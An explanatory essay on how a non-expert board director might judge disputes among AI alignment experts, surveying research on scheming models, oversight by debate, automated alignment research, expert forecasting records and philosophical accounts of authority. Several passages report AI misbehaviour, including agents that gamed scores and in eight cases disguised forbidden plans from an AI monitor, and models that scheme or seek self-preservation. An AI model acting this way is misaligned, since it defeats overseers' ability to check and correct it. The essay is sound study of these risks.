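Their objection mainly weakens the case for confidence. If someone says disaster is nearly certain, but his theory rules out nothing that anyone could observe beforehand, the director has no reason to share his certainty. But a claim that is hard to test can still be true. The cookie analogy works because people have long experience with co-workers, hardly any of whom poison their colleagues. Nobody has comparable experience with systems more capable than people. Developers have also trained AI models to seem friendly, so a friendly manner is weaker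 evidence in a model than in a co-worker.

The optimistic forecast is no easier to test. Barnett and colleagues expect correction to keep working as AI systems become able to resist it, which is also a prediction about systems that do not exist. They also have a stake in the forecast, since by their own account critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

The director could ask both camps for a forecast about the next model or two. Yudkowsky writes, for example, that a problem suppressed by a patch in a weaker model may come back in a more capable one. If he named the problem, the model and a date, and his critics predicted that the problem would not return by then, a novice could check who was right.

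### Which alignment research can people check?

Predictions of catastrophe are a small part of what alignment researchers produce. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. They judge the first by whether a number went up, such as a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). This kind includes much of the research that makes AI more capable. In the second, which Carlsmith calls normal science, people check whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts and whether the mathematics is correct. He includes mathematical proof here because people have strong, long-established methods for checking it. The third is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it, without experiments or proofs. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political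 debate, where he considers humanity's record of reaching agreement much weaker.

Much alignment research is normal science in this sense. If the optimist reports that a new training method made a model give fewer false answers, another laboratory can repeat the experiment. If he adds that the model will therefore be trustworthy when it runs a company's computer systems unsupervised, he is doing conceptual research. The director's two researchers agree on the trial results but disagree about what they imply, so repeating the trials would not help her.

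Carlsmith thinks alignment research that people can check could help with the rest. Developers could set large numbers of AI systems to work on alignment experiments whose results people can judge. Some of those experiments would test methods of evaluation, for instance by checking whether models that work honestly on tasks people can grade also do so on harder ones. He is hopeful but does not know how widely such methods will apply. For example, it seems hard to him to use them to help average workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, evaluate new research in string theory. The director is not much better equipped to evaluate alignment research.

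### How honest research can add up to a wrong answer

Several AI companies favour a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argued that this research could convince everyone that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is scheming to sabotage the work.

Such research aims to produce what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The estimate must be calibrated, so that if assessors put the risk at 1% for each of a hundred models, about one of them is scheming. To support a release, it must also show that the risk is low. The assessment may be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), a report or one person's judgement. The director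 will rely on some such assessment on Thursday, even if nobody has written it down.

Some tasks in alignment research are crisp, like writing the code for an experiment, and experts can agree on whether the result is right. Others are fuzzy, with no clear criteria of success. A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. People find it hard to define what makes a photograph a photograph of a bus, for instance, but they easily recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy and also prone to systematic errors in human judgement. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light waves, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists had time to correct their mistake through later experiments, but if an alignment team wrongly calls a model safe,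 the correction may come too late, after the model has been released.

Two hard-to-supervise tasks are especially important. The first is judging how well indirect measurements predict a model's conduct. Researchers cannot safely test an advanced model by deploying it where it could do serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers in honesty tests or patterns in its internal computations. The second is combining many results into one estimate. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be misleading.

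Agreement among papers is weaker evidence that a model is honest when the papers all rely on the same theory. Suppose, using invented figures, that a board starts out thinking a model is as likely to be scheming as honest. Every paper then reports a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds of scheming. But suppose they share a theory that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model would produce reassuring results as often as an honest one. The odds of scheming then stay above 1 to 10, however many papers the board reads.

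| Reassuring papers | Probability of scheming, independent papers | Probability of scheming, shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

After ten papers, the risk is more than ninety times what a board would estimate if it treated them as independent, and another ninety papers barely reduce the risk. Yet each paper might be free of mistakes and openly state that it assumes the theory. The error arises when somebody combines the papers as if they were independent, so reviewers who read them one at a time would not find it. Somebody also has to supply the 10% figure, and no obvious experiment would measure it.

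Human researchers make errors like this too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to spot. Developers train agents to produce work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that judges miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one agent share weights and training data, so their mistakes are more alike than those of a human team. Agents can also write more papers than anyone has time to read carefully, and may eventually offer arguments that no human can follow.

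Developers would therefore need agents that do well at tasks that are hard to supervise, but human approval is too unreliable to train them directly. Developers could instead train an agent on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design better ones. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent will have learned to predict the wrong thing. Developers could also split a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge. But some of the smaller questions will still be matters of opinion, and existing schemes have no good method for combining answers whose errors are correlated.

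Bowkis and colleagues show how this could happen but do not estimate how likely it is. Christiano's point about gradual progress also applies here. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a bad assessment method might first cause a small, visible failure. That would give some protection against careless errors, but less against a model that hides its faults.

### Is checking easier than doing?

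Solving a sudoku takes longer than checking a solution. Christiano thinks most research is like this, and that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He therefore thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident in saying that people could not check an advanced AI system's proposals. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives an example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if an AI model points to a possible bug, a programmer can much more easily tell whether it is one.

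Leike's programmer only has to confirm a flaw that something else has found. Confirming that a program has no serious flaws takes much more work, but is closer to what a board needs before a release. As an extreme example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. In practice, a customer could reject any program too tangled to understand and ask for a simpler one. A board could likewise refuse any model whose developers could not plainly demonstrate its safety, but for now that might mean refusing all the most capable models.

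In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) doubts that people can reliably buy thinking they could not do themselves. His uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write a customer-tracking app and got a slow, buggy mess. Wentworth believes that outsourcing mostly succeeds when the client could have done the work, or is buying a standard product whose quality other experts police. Jonathan Paulson objected in the comments that this argument would also rule out things companies routinely do. Apple makes iPhones although Tim Cook could not design one alone, and Boeing makes aeroplanes although its chief executive could not fully design one.

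Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, argued that people can buy expertise they lack as long as they can recognise success. The iPhone and Covid vaccines were hard to create, but anyone could see that the phone made calls and played music, and a conventional trial could show that the vaccines worked. Louis XV had the money to reward whoever invented a smallpox vaccine, but in his day there was no standard way to tell whether a medicine was effective. Wentworth accepted most of this argument. The two also largely agreed that in alignment, bad solutions can look convincing and nobody yet has a reliable way to verify a good one.

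Simon Fischer pointed out that Wentworth's uncle could at least see that his app was slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle still couldn't tell which developers were competent. His uncle learned that he had chosen badly by using what they built, which is tolerable with a customer database but much less so with a frontier model.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of the difference between his outlook and Christiano's to whether solutions are generally easy to check. He reasons that if they are, delegating the work is viable. But some parts of alignment may be easier to check than others, and researchers can sometimes turn a question that is hard to check into one that is easy to check.

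One such question is whether the optimist's search of the model's internal computations would have found a hidden tendency to misbehave. A third team could test this by training such a tendency into some copies of the model and giving the optimist a mix of altered and unaltered copies, without saying which were which. The director could understand the optimist's score without understanding his method. Karnofsky favours building deliberately flawed models for research, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related exercise in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another looks for them.

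A low score would show that the pessimist was right about the method, but not that the model was dangerous. If the score were high, she could still argue that planted habits are easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Even so, the director would have much better evidence than the optimist's word. Alignment looks more like one of Nguyen's swamps than a true island, because tests exist, though they are obscure or slow and some of the most important have yet to be run.

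### Could AI systems do the checking?

AI agents can already do some alignment research when a test can measure whether they have succeeded. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to correct ten faults in small AI models, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. Each agent surveyed earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect result. It combined several benchmarks, and a method had to improve all of them to score above zero.

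Each fault also had one benchmark that the agents never saw, and their top-scoring method beat the original model on all ten. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents with a human's idea did not help. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

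The comparison with the humans was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. The test for damage to a model's other abilities was also loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods still passed because the test was too small to distinguish such a drop from chance.

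Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because a benchmark could judge the results, and they warn that agents may perform worse on research that is harder to supervise. Some agents still cheated, and an AI monitor caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods. In most of these, the agent retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system reviewing it. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the reviewer itself ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may miss some of the same problems the agents miss, and the count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected.

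Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers could train AI advisers to be reliable on questions that people cannot answer themselves. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* (2025), he proposes that human graders reward models for investigating well, for instance by changing their conclusions when the evidence changes. The graders would use questions they had no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment. Developers could check the advisers by withholding everything written after 2020 and testing whether the advisers forecast later events and rediscover later research.

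That would give the director a track record she could understand. Clymer accepts that his plan fails if a model is only pretending to seek the truth. Critics raise a more ordinary problem, that AI research may have flaws too subtle for anyone to tell it from good work. In that case, success on questions with known answers would be uncertain evidence of success on questions without them.

In another proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with non-expert human judges on questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies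 of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers in short written turns.

Debate raised individual human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Random guessing between the two answers would have scored 50%, and the judges still got more than two in five questions wrong after debate. Their accuracy did not improve when they questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong. Groups of people with weighted votes improved more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, although that drop may be due to chance.

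Debate may also become less reliable as AI systems become more capable and people need more help checking them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier tests of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four methods succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

A debate judge relies on true arguments being more persuasive than false ones, and AI systems are now very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In three of them, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy in written conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the issues, had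 spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more. In the other experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

These experiments make persuasiveness an even poorer sign of knowledge than it was when Goldman warned about well-coached witnesses, although they did not test whether AI can talk people into false technical claims. In the debates that Carro and colleagues staged, the same model argued for both the right answer and the wrong one.

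The advantage came largely from volume. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, debaters who had received extra coaching matched it. The AI systems' lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

The board of directors could require every adviser, human or AI, to submit no more than a few pages, several days before the vote. The better-informed side might still lose, but the directors would have time to get someone else to check the most important claims.

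## What do AI experts disagree about, and how good is their record?

The director could ask what experts in general think instead of choosing between two researchers, but she would have to decide whose opinions to count. People who build AI systems have the most visible achievements, since anyone can see that a chatbot works, but they may know much less about how it could go wrong. Alignment researchers have spent more time on her question. Forecasters can show her their accuracy scores, mostly on questions about politics and economics. Economists and political scientists may know little about neural networks, but they know more about how companies and governments respond to trouble, which partly determines the danger.

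The director could also ask all the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. If the director consulted only one member of this panel, the answer would depend heavily on which one she picked.

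### Do AI experts know the arguments about alignment?

AI experts may disagree partly because many of them have never studied alignment. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Roughly two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with eight technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI, then read one of four short articles and rated the statements again.

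Two of the terms are central to alignment research. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. Scalable oversight means methods for evaluating and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people, such as debate between two systems. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58% were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight. (His abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

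Even so, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements.

Field suspects that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI system, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI may read more about alignment. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. Reading articles about AI risk did not measurably change anyone's mind, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

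People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents expected advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. Gaps in vocabulary also extend beyond alignment, since 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine learning theory.

Field's sample cannot show what AI experts as a whole believe. About 85 people agreed that researchers should be concerned, but nearly 980 never replied. Depending on what the people who didn't reply think, the share who agree among everyone he emailed could be from 8% to 98%. The safety researchers came mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. The average scores they gave are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

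The director can still use the main finding. If a celebrated computer scientist tells her that the pessimist is talking nonsense, she can ask him to explain the pessimist's argument in terms the pessimist would accept, which some celebrated computer scientists could not do.

### Disagreement among people who know the arguments

Even safety researchers who know the literature disagree about how AI might cause harm and what form human-level AI will take. In 2024 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published *Big Picture AI Safety*, a summary of 17 interviews with experts in the field. Seven of the experts accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which a misaligned AI system takes over the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about slower damage, such as extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language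 models of the time, and four expected something quite different.

They also disagreed about their own field's mistakes. Some thought safety advocates had fuelled a race by supporting the leading AI companies, while others thought advocates had been wrong to call for a pause. Several complained that the field relied too much on theoretical argument.

The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, so the counts are minimums. They also probably understate how divided experts are, because everyone interviewed took the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously and nobody was available from MIRI, which many interviewees criticised. The interviews ended in February 2024, so some of these experts may have changed their minds since.

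### Superforecasters and domain experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were safety-minded experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. The rest were superforecasters, whose claim to authority was their record of unusually accurate predictions, generally about events less than two years away. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money by persuading others.

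The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that the median AI expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a 0.38% chance. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

Months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, which is less likely to embarrass them when the forecast concerns a distant year and can't be checked until then.

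The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Superforecasters did better at this, and the people who did best tended to give lower estimates of risk. This might be a reason to believe the lower estimates, although Hadshar points out that the superforecasters won by predicting each other, and they are a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

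The experts were an unusual group too. According to the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), about 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. One reader also cited a separate survey of the public, in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a million-fold. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller among tournament participants because they were more used to thinking about probabilities. Even a much smaller effect would matter, since the two groups' estimates were 3% and 0.38%.

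In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them work on their disagreement for eight weeks. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain the disagreement.

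Different expectations about technology also don't explain much of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking. But the worried group expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. The worried group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

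The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find a model with dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

### What happened to the near-term forecasts?

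The tournament also included questions about the next few years, and the Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 out of 172 that have been resolved so far. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts.

| Forecast made in 2022 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
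|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | It did, in July 2025 |
| Average probability given to what happened on four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad | 24.6% | 9.7% | All four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

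The experts may have forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters because they expected faster change in general, not because they understood the subject better. They also expected faster change on the climate questions, and did worse there because green technology didn't move quickly. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

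More recent forecasts of AI progress have also tended to be too cautious. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Developments they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

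The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. His own forecast was little better. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

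Some forecasts were accurate, and others were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median respondent to one survey predicted a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the best result was 40.7%. The same survey was off by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The *AI 2027* scenario, which depicted superintelligence arriving within three years, overestimated the pace of progress. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

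Forecasters have been revising their views, and superforecasters have revised theirs the most. In a spring 2026 survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Both groups expected AI to complete tasks of about three and a half hours at that success rate by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

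### Does being right about capabilities mean being right about safety?

Even if company leaders have the best record of predicting AI progress, that record doesn't give the director a reason to trust them about safety. They see unreleased models and decide what to build next, which helps them predict what AI will be able to do but not whether it will be safe. Hanania makes a related distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but that their predictions of a transformed world have yet to come true. Whether developers can keep more capable systems aligned is a separate question.

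The tournament provides a rough test of whether people who are better at near-term forecasting hold a particular view of long-term danger. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ noticeably in their views on AI risk.

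This result does not rule out a weak connection, since a true correlation of 0.1 could easily go unnoticed with 169 participants. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and with so few questions, luck probably accounts for much of the difference between participants' scores, which would hide a real connection. The institute could only compare accuracy with beliefs about risk, because nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are correct.

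Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. When two groups make similar near-term forecasts, scoring those forecasts cannot show which group is right about 2100.

Forecasts of capabilities do still matter to an estimate of risk. In May and June 2026, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if progress until 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is so rapid that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Suppose the director accepts both numbers and, for simplicity, treats these as the only two possibilities. If she thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, her overall estimate is 3.6%:

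0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If she concludes from Todd's scoring that rapid progress is 80% likely, her estimate rises to 8.4%. She can therefore use experts' records on capabilities to decide whose view of progress to use in this calculation, but not to check the 10%, which depends on how well alignment and society's response would work under conditions no one has seen.

The same panel suggests that superforecasters are now at least as worried as experts about some AI risks. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. This is a much smaller disaster than the ones in the 2022 tournament, so the figures do not show that superforecasters now share the experts' view of extinction risk.

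The director might prefer to consult an AI forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best ones now equal or beat the best people on standard questions, such as who will win an election. But her question is conditional, because she wants to know how much more likely serious harm would be if the company released the model now instead of in six months. About a year before that report, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on standard ones. They have improved since, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

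### Are the most respected experts more accurate?

Without a useful track record, the director will be inclined to trust whoever other experts respect most. Research in other fields gives her reason to hesitate. As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He began collecting experts' forecasts and waiting to see what happened. He reported in his 2005 book that political experts on average did little better than chance, and that those most in demand with journalists tended to do worse than their obscure colleagues.

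Journalists may simply be bad at choosing experts. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) asked experts themselves to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, then compared the predictions with the results. The experts largely agreed about who among them was best, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did well.

That finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify the best alignment researchers by asking their peers. Burgman and colleagues could detect the mismatch because their questions had known answers. Alignment researchers might agree just as readily on who the leading figures are, but nobody could yet check those figures' judgment on the most important questions.

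Burgman and colleagues recommend consulting broadly defined groups instead of a few eminent people. The tournament supports this, because the median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, though it still did not beat the simple extrapolation of trends. Taking a median cancels out errors in different directions, so it would not have helped much with AI progress, where most people were wrong in the same direction.

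### Building a scientific consensus

Tetlock doubts that forecasting contests can settle these disputes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a poor fit for such contests because feedback on accuracy arrives slowly and short-term events that stand in for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

In a 2026 piece on Planned Obsolescence, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes relying on ordinary science. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are true. Scientists likewise refuse to count many arguments that would sway a reasonable individual. This makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 the warming that human carbon dioxide emissions would cause, and Cotra reckons a scientific consensus took about eighty years to form. But the strict standards meant that people who began with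 very different beliefs, or had something to gain from the answer, could eventually accept the same facts.

Cotra takes the danger from AI very seriously but wants governments to keep requiring scientific evidence, because she thinks a looser standard would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than sensible AI rules. She also thinks the usual pace of science has a serious chance of getting everyone killed. AI is already changing faster than researchers can study it. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to slow programmers down slightly. When it tried to study newer tools, the experiment failed because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of having to do their normal tasks without AI.

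Cotra hopes the evidence will also arrive faster. People once argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and people now do all three. Researchers have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. Cotra expects a consensus to form as researchers run experiments, argue about how to interpret them and see whose predictions come true. It would be far less solid than the consensus on tobacco or climate change, but she thinks it could be firm enough to justify serious technical standards in time.

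She is most convincing about facts that researchers can observe in existing models. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 experiment were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds, and the worried group said that years without such demonstrations would reassure them. But the two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions were about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. A research programme aimed at agreement would have to run both sets of tests, and ideally have each side write down beforehand what it would conclude from the results.

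Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. A consensus could therefore form quickly once a few respected people changed theirs. But it would be less informative to the director, because many experts would have joined it by following their colleagues.

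## Should those who know more have the final say?

Suppose the experts did agree that the pessimist understands the model better than anyone else. She would still have no vote. Whether she should have one, or even the only one, is an old question in political philosophy. Plato wanted philosophers to rule because they knew best, and rule by those who know more is now called epistocracy. Few people defend it. Some of the objections would hold even if everybody could recognise the experts, while others depend on how hard it is to recognise them.

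### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Joseph Raz asks what could justify a person in subjecting his will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception" of authority, has two main conditions. First, the person must be likely to act better on the reasons he already has by following the other's directives than by working out what to do himself. Second, acting well in the matter must be more important than deciding for himself. For example, someone might make a better marriage by obeying a matchmaker, but many people would rather choose for themselves.

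Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The members want the club to run well, the board is better placed to judge what that requires, and hardly anyone needs to decide about inflatable slides for herself. The members therefore have reason to obey. Raz thinks the ban also replaces the reasons the board considered, so a member should not reopen the question each time she wants to bring a slide.

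By this standard, the director should obey the pessimist if doing so would improve the director's decisions about the model. But Raz adds that people must be able to find out who meets his conditions, writing that "to exist authorities must be knowable" (quoted in Kirby, 2017, *The Service Conception*). If the board has no reliable way to tell which researcher would guide it better, neither has authority over it, even if one of them would be an excellent guide.

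Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, explains why. An expert's authority is meant to make up for a novice's poor judgement, and it cannot do that if she judges experts as poorly as she judges the subject. Suppose that when the two researchers disagree, the better one is right 90% of the time. The director can pick out the better one 60% of the time, whether or not that researcher happens to be right on this occasion. If she obeys whichever one she picks, she will be right 58% of the time:

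0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

If she would have been right 60% of the time on her own, obeying has made her slightly less accurate. She would have to recognise the better researcher more than 62.5% of the time to benefit from obeying.

Kirby thinks Raz is inconsistent about this condition. Raz needs it to say that people who obey an authority still rely on their own judgement, but he has to drop it to defend governments that act on truths about the good life that some citizens reject. Without the condition, the pessimist might have authority over a board that could never discover it, which would not help the board on Thursday.

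Authority can also rest on the need for a single decision. If the engineers followed the pessimist and the sales staff followed the optimist, the company could not act. A board vote gives them one decision to follow, which is a reason to obey it even if the directors know little. Viehoff distinguishes this kind of authority, which belongs to an office, from the authority a person might have as an expert. Employees are better off with a well-informed person in the office whether or not they can tell that she is well informed. But whoever appoints her has to judge her competence, and the worse he is at reading the signs of competence, the less he should trust them. Viehoff also warns that a rule written to last for decades may select for abilities that suit today's problems and exclude the people needed for later ones.

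### Being right and being the boss

Raz's test worries some philosophers because a sufficiently expert dictator might pass it. *The Limits of Razian Authority* examines this objection, which Scott Hershovitz raised. David Estlund thinks it is a mistake to infer that people should have power because they know more, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked the economist Bryan Caplan in a 2006 exchange on Cato Unbound. If whoever knows best may rule, then Catholics may rule if Catholicism is true, and if they were powerful enough, they wouldn't have to convince anyone else. Estlund thinks the argument is no better when it is made for economists.

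Patients do what doctors tell them, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, as Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. Medicine is therefore not the counterexample it may seem to be, because most people have never consented to their government, and people outside the director's company have not consented to the risks of its model.

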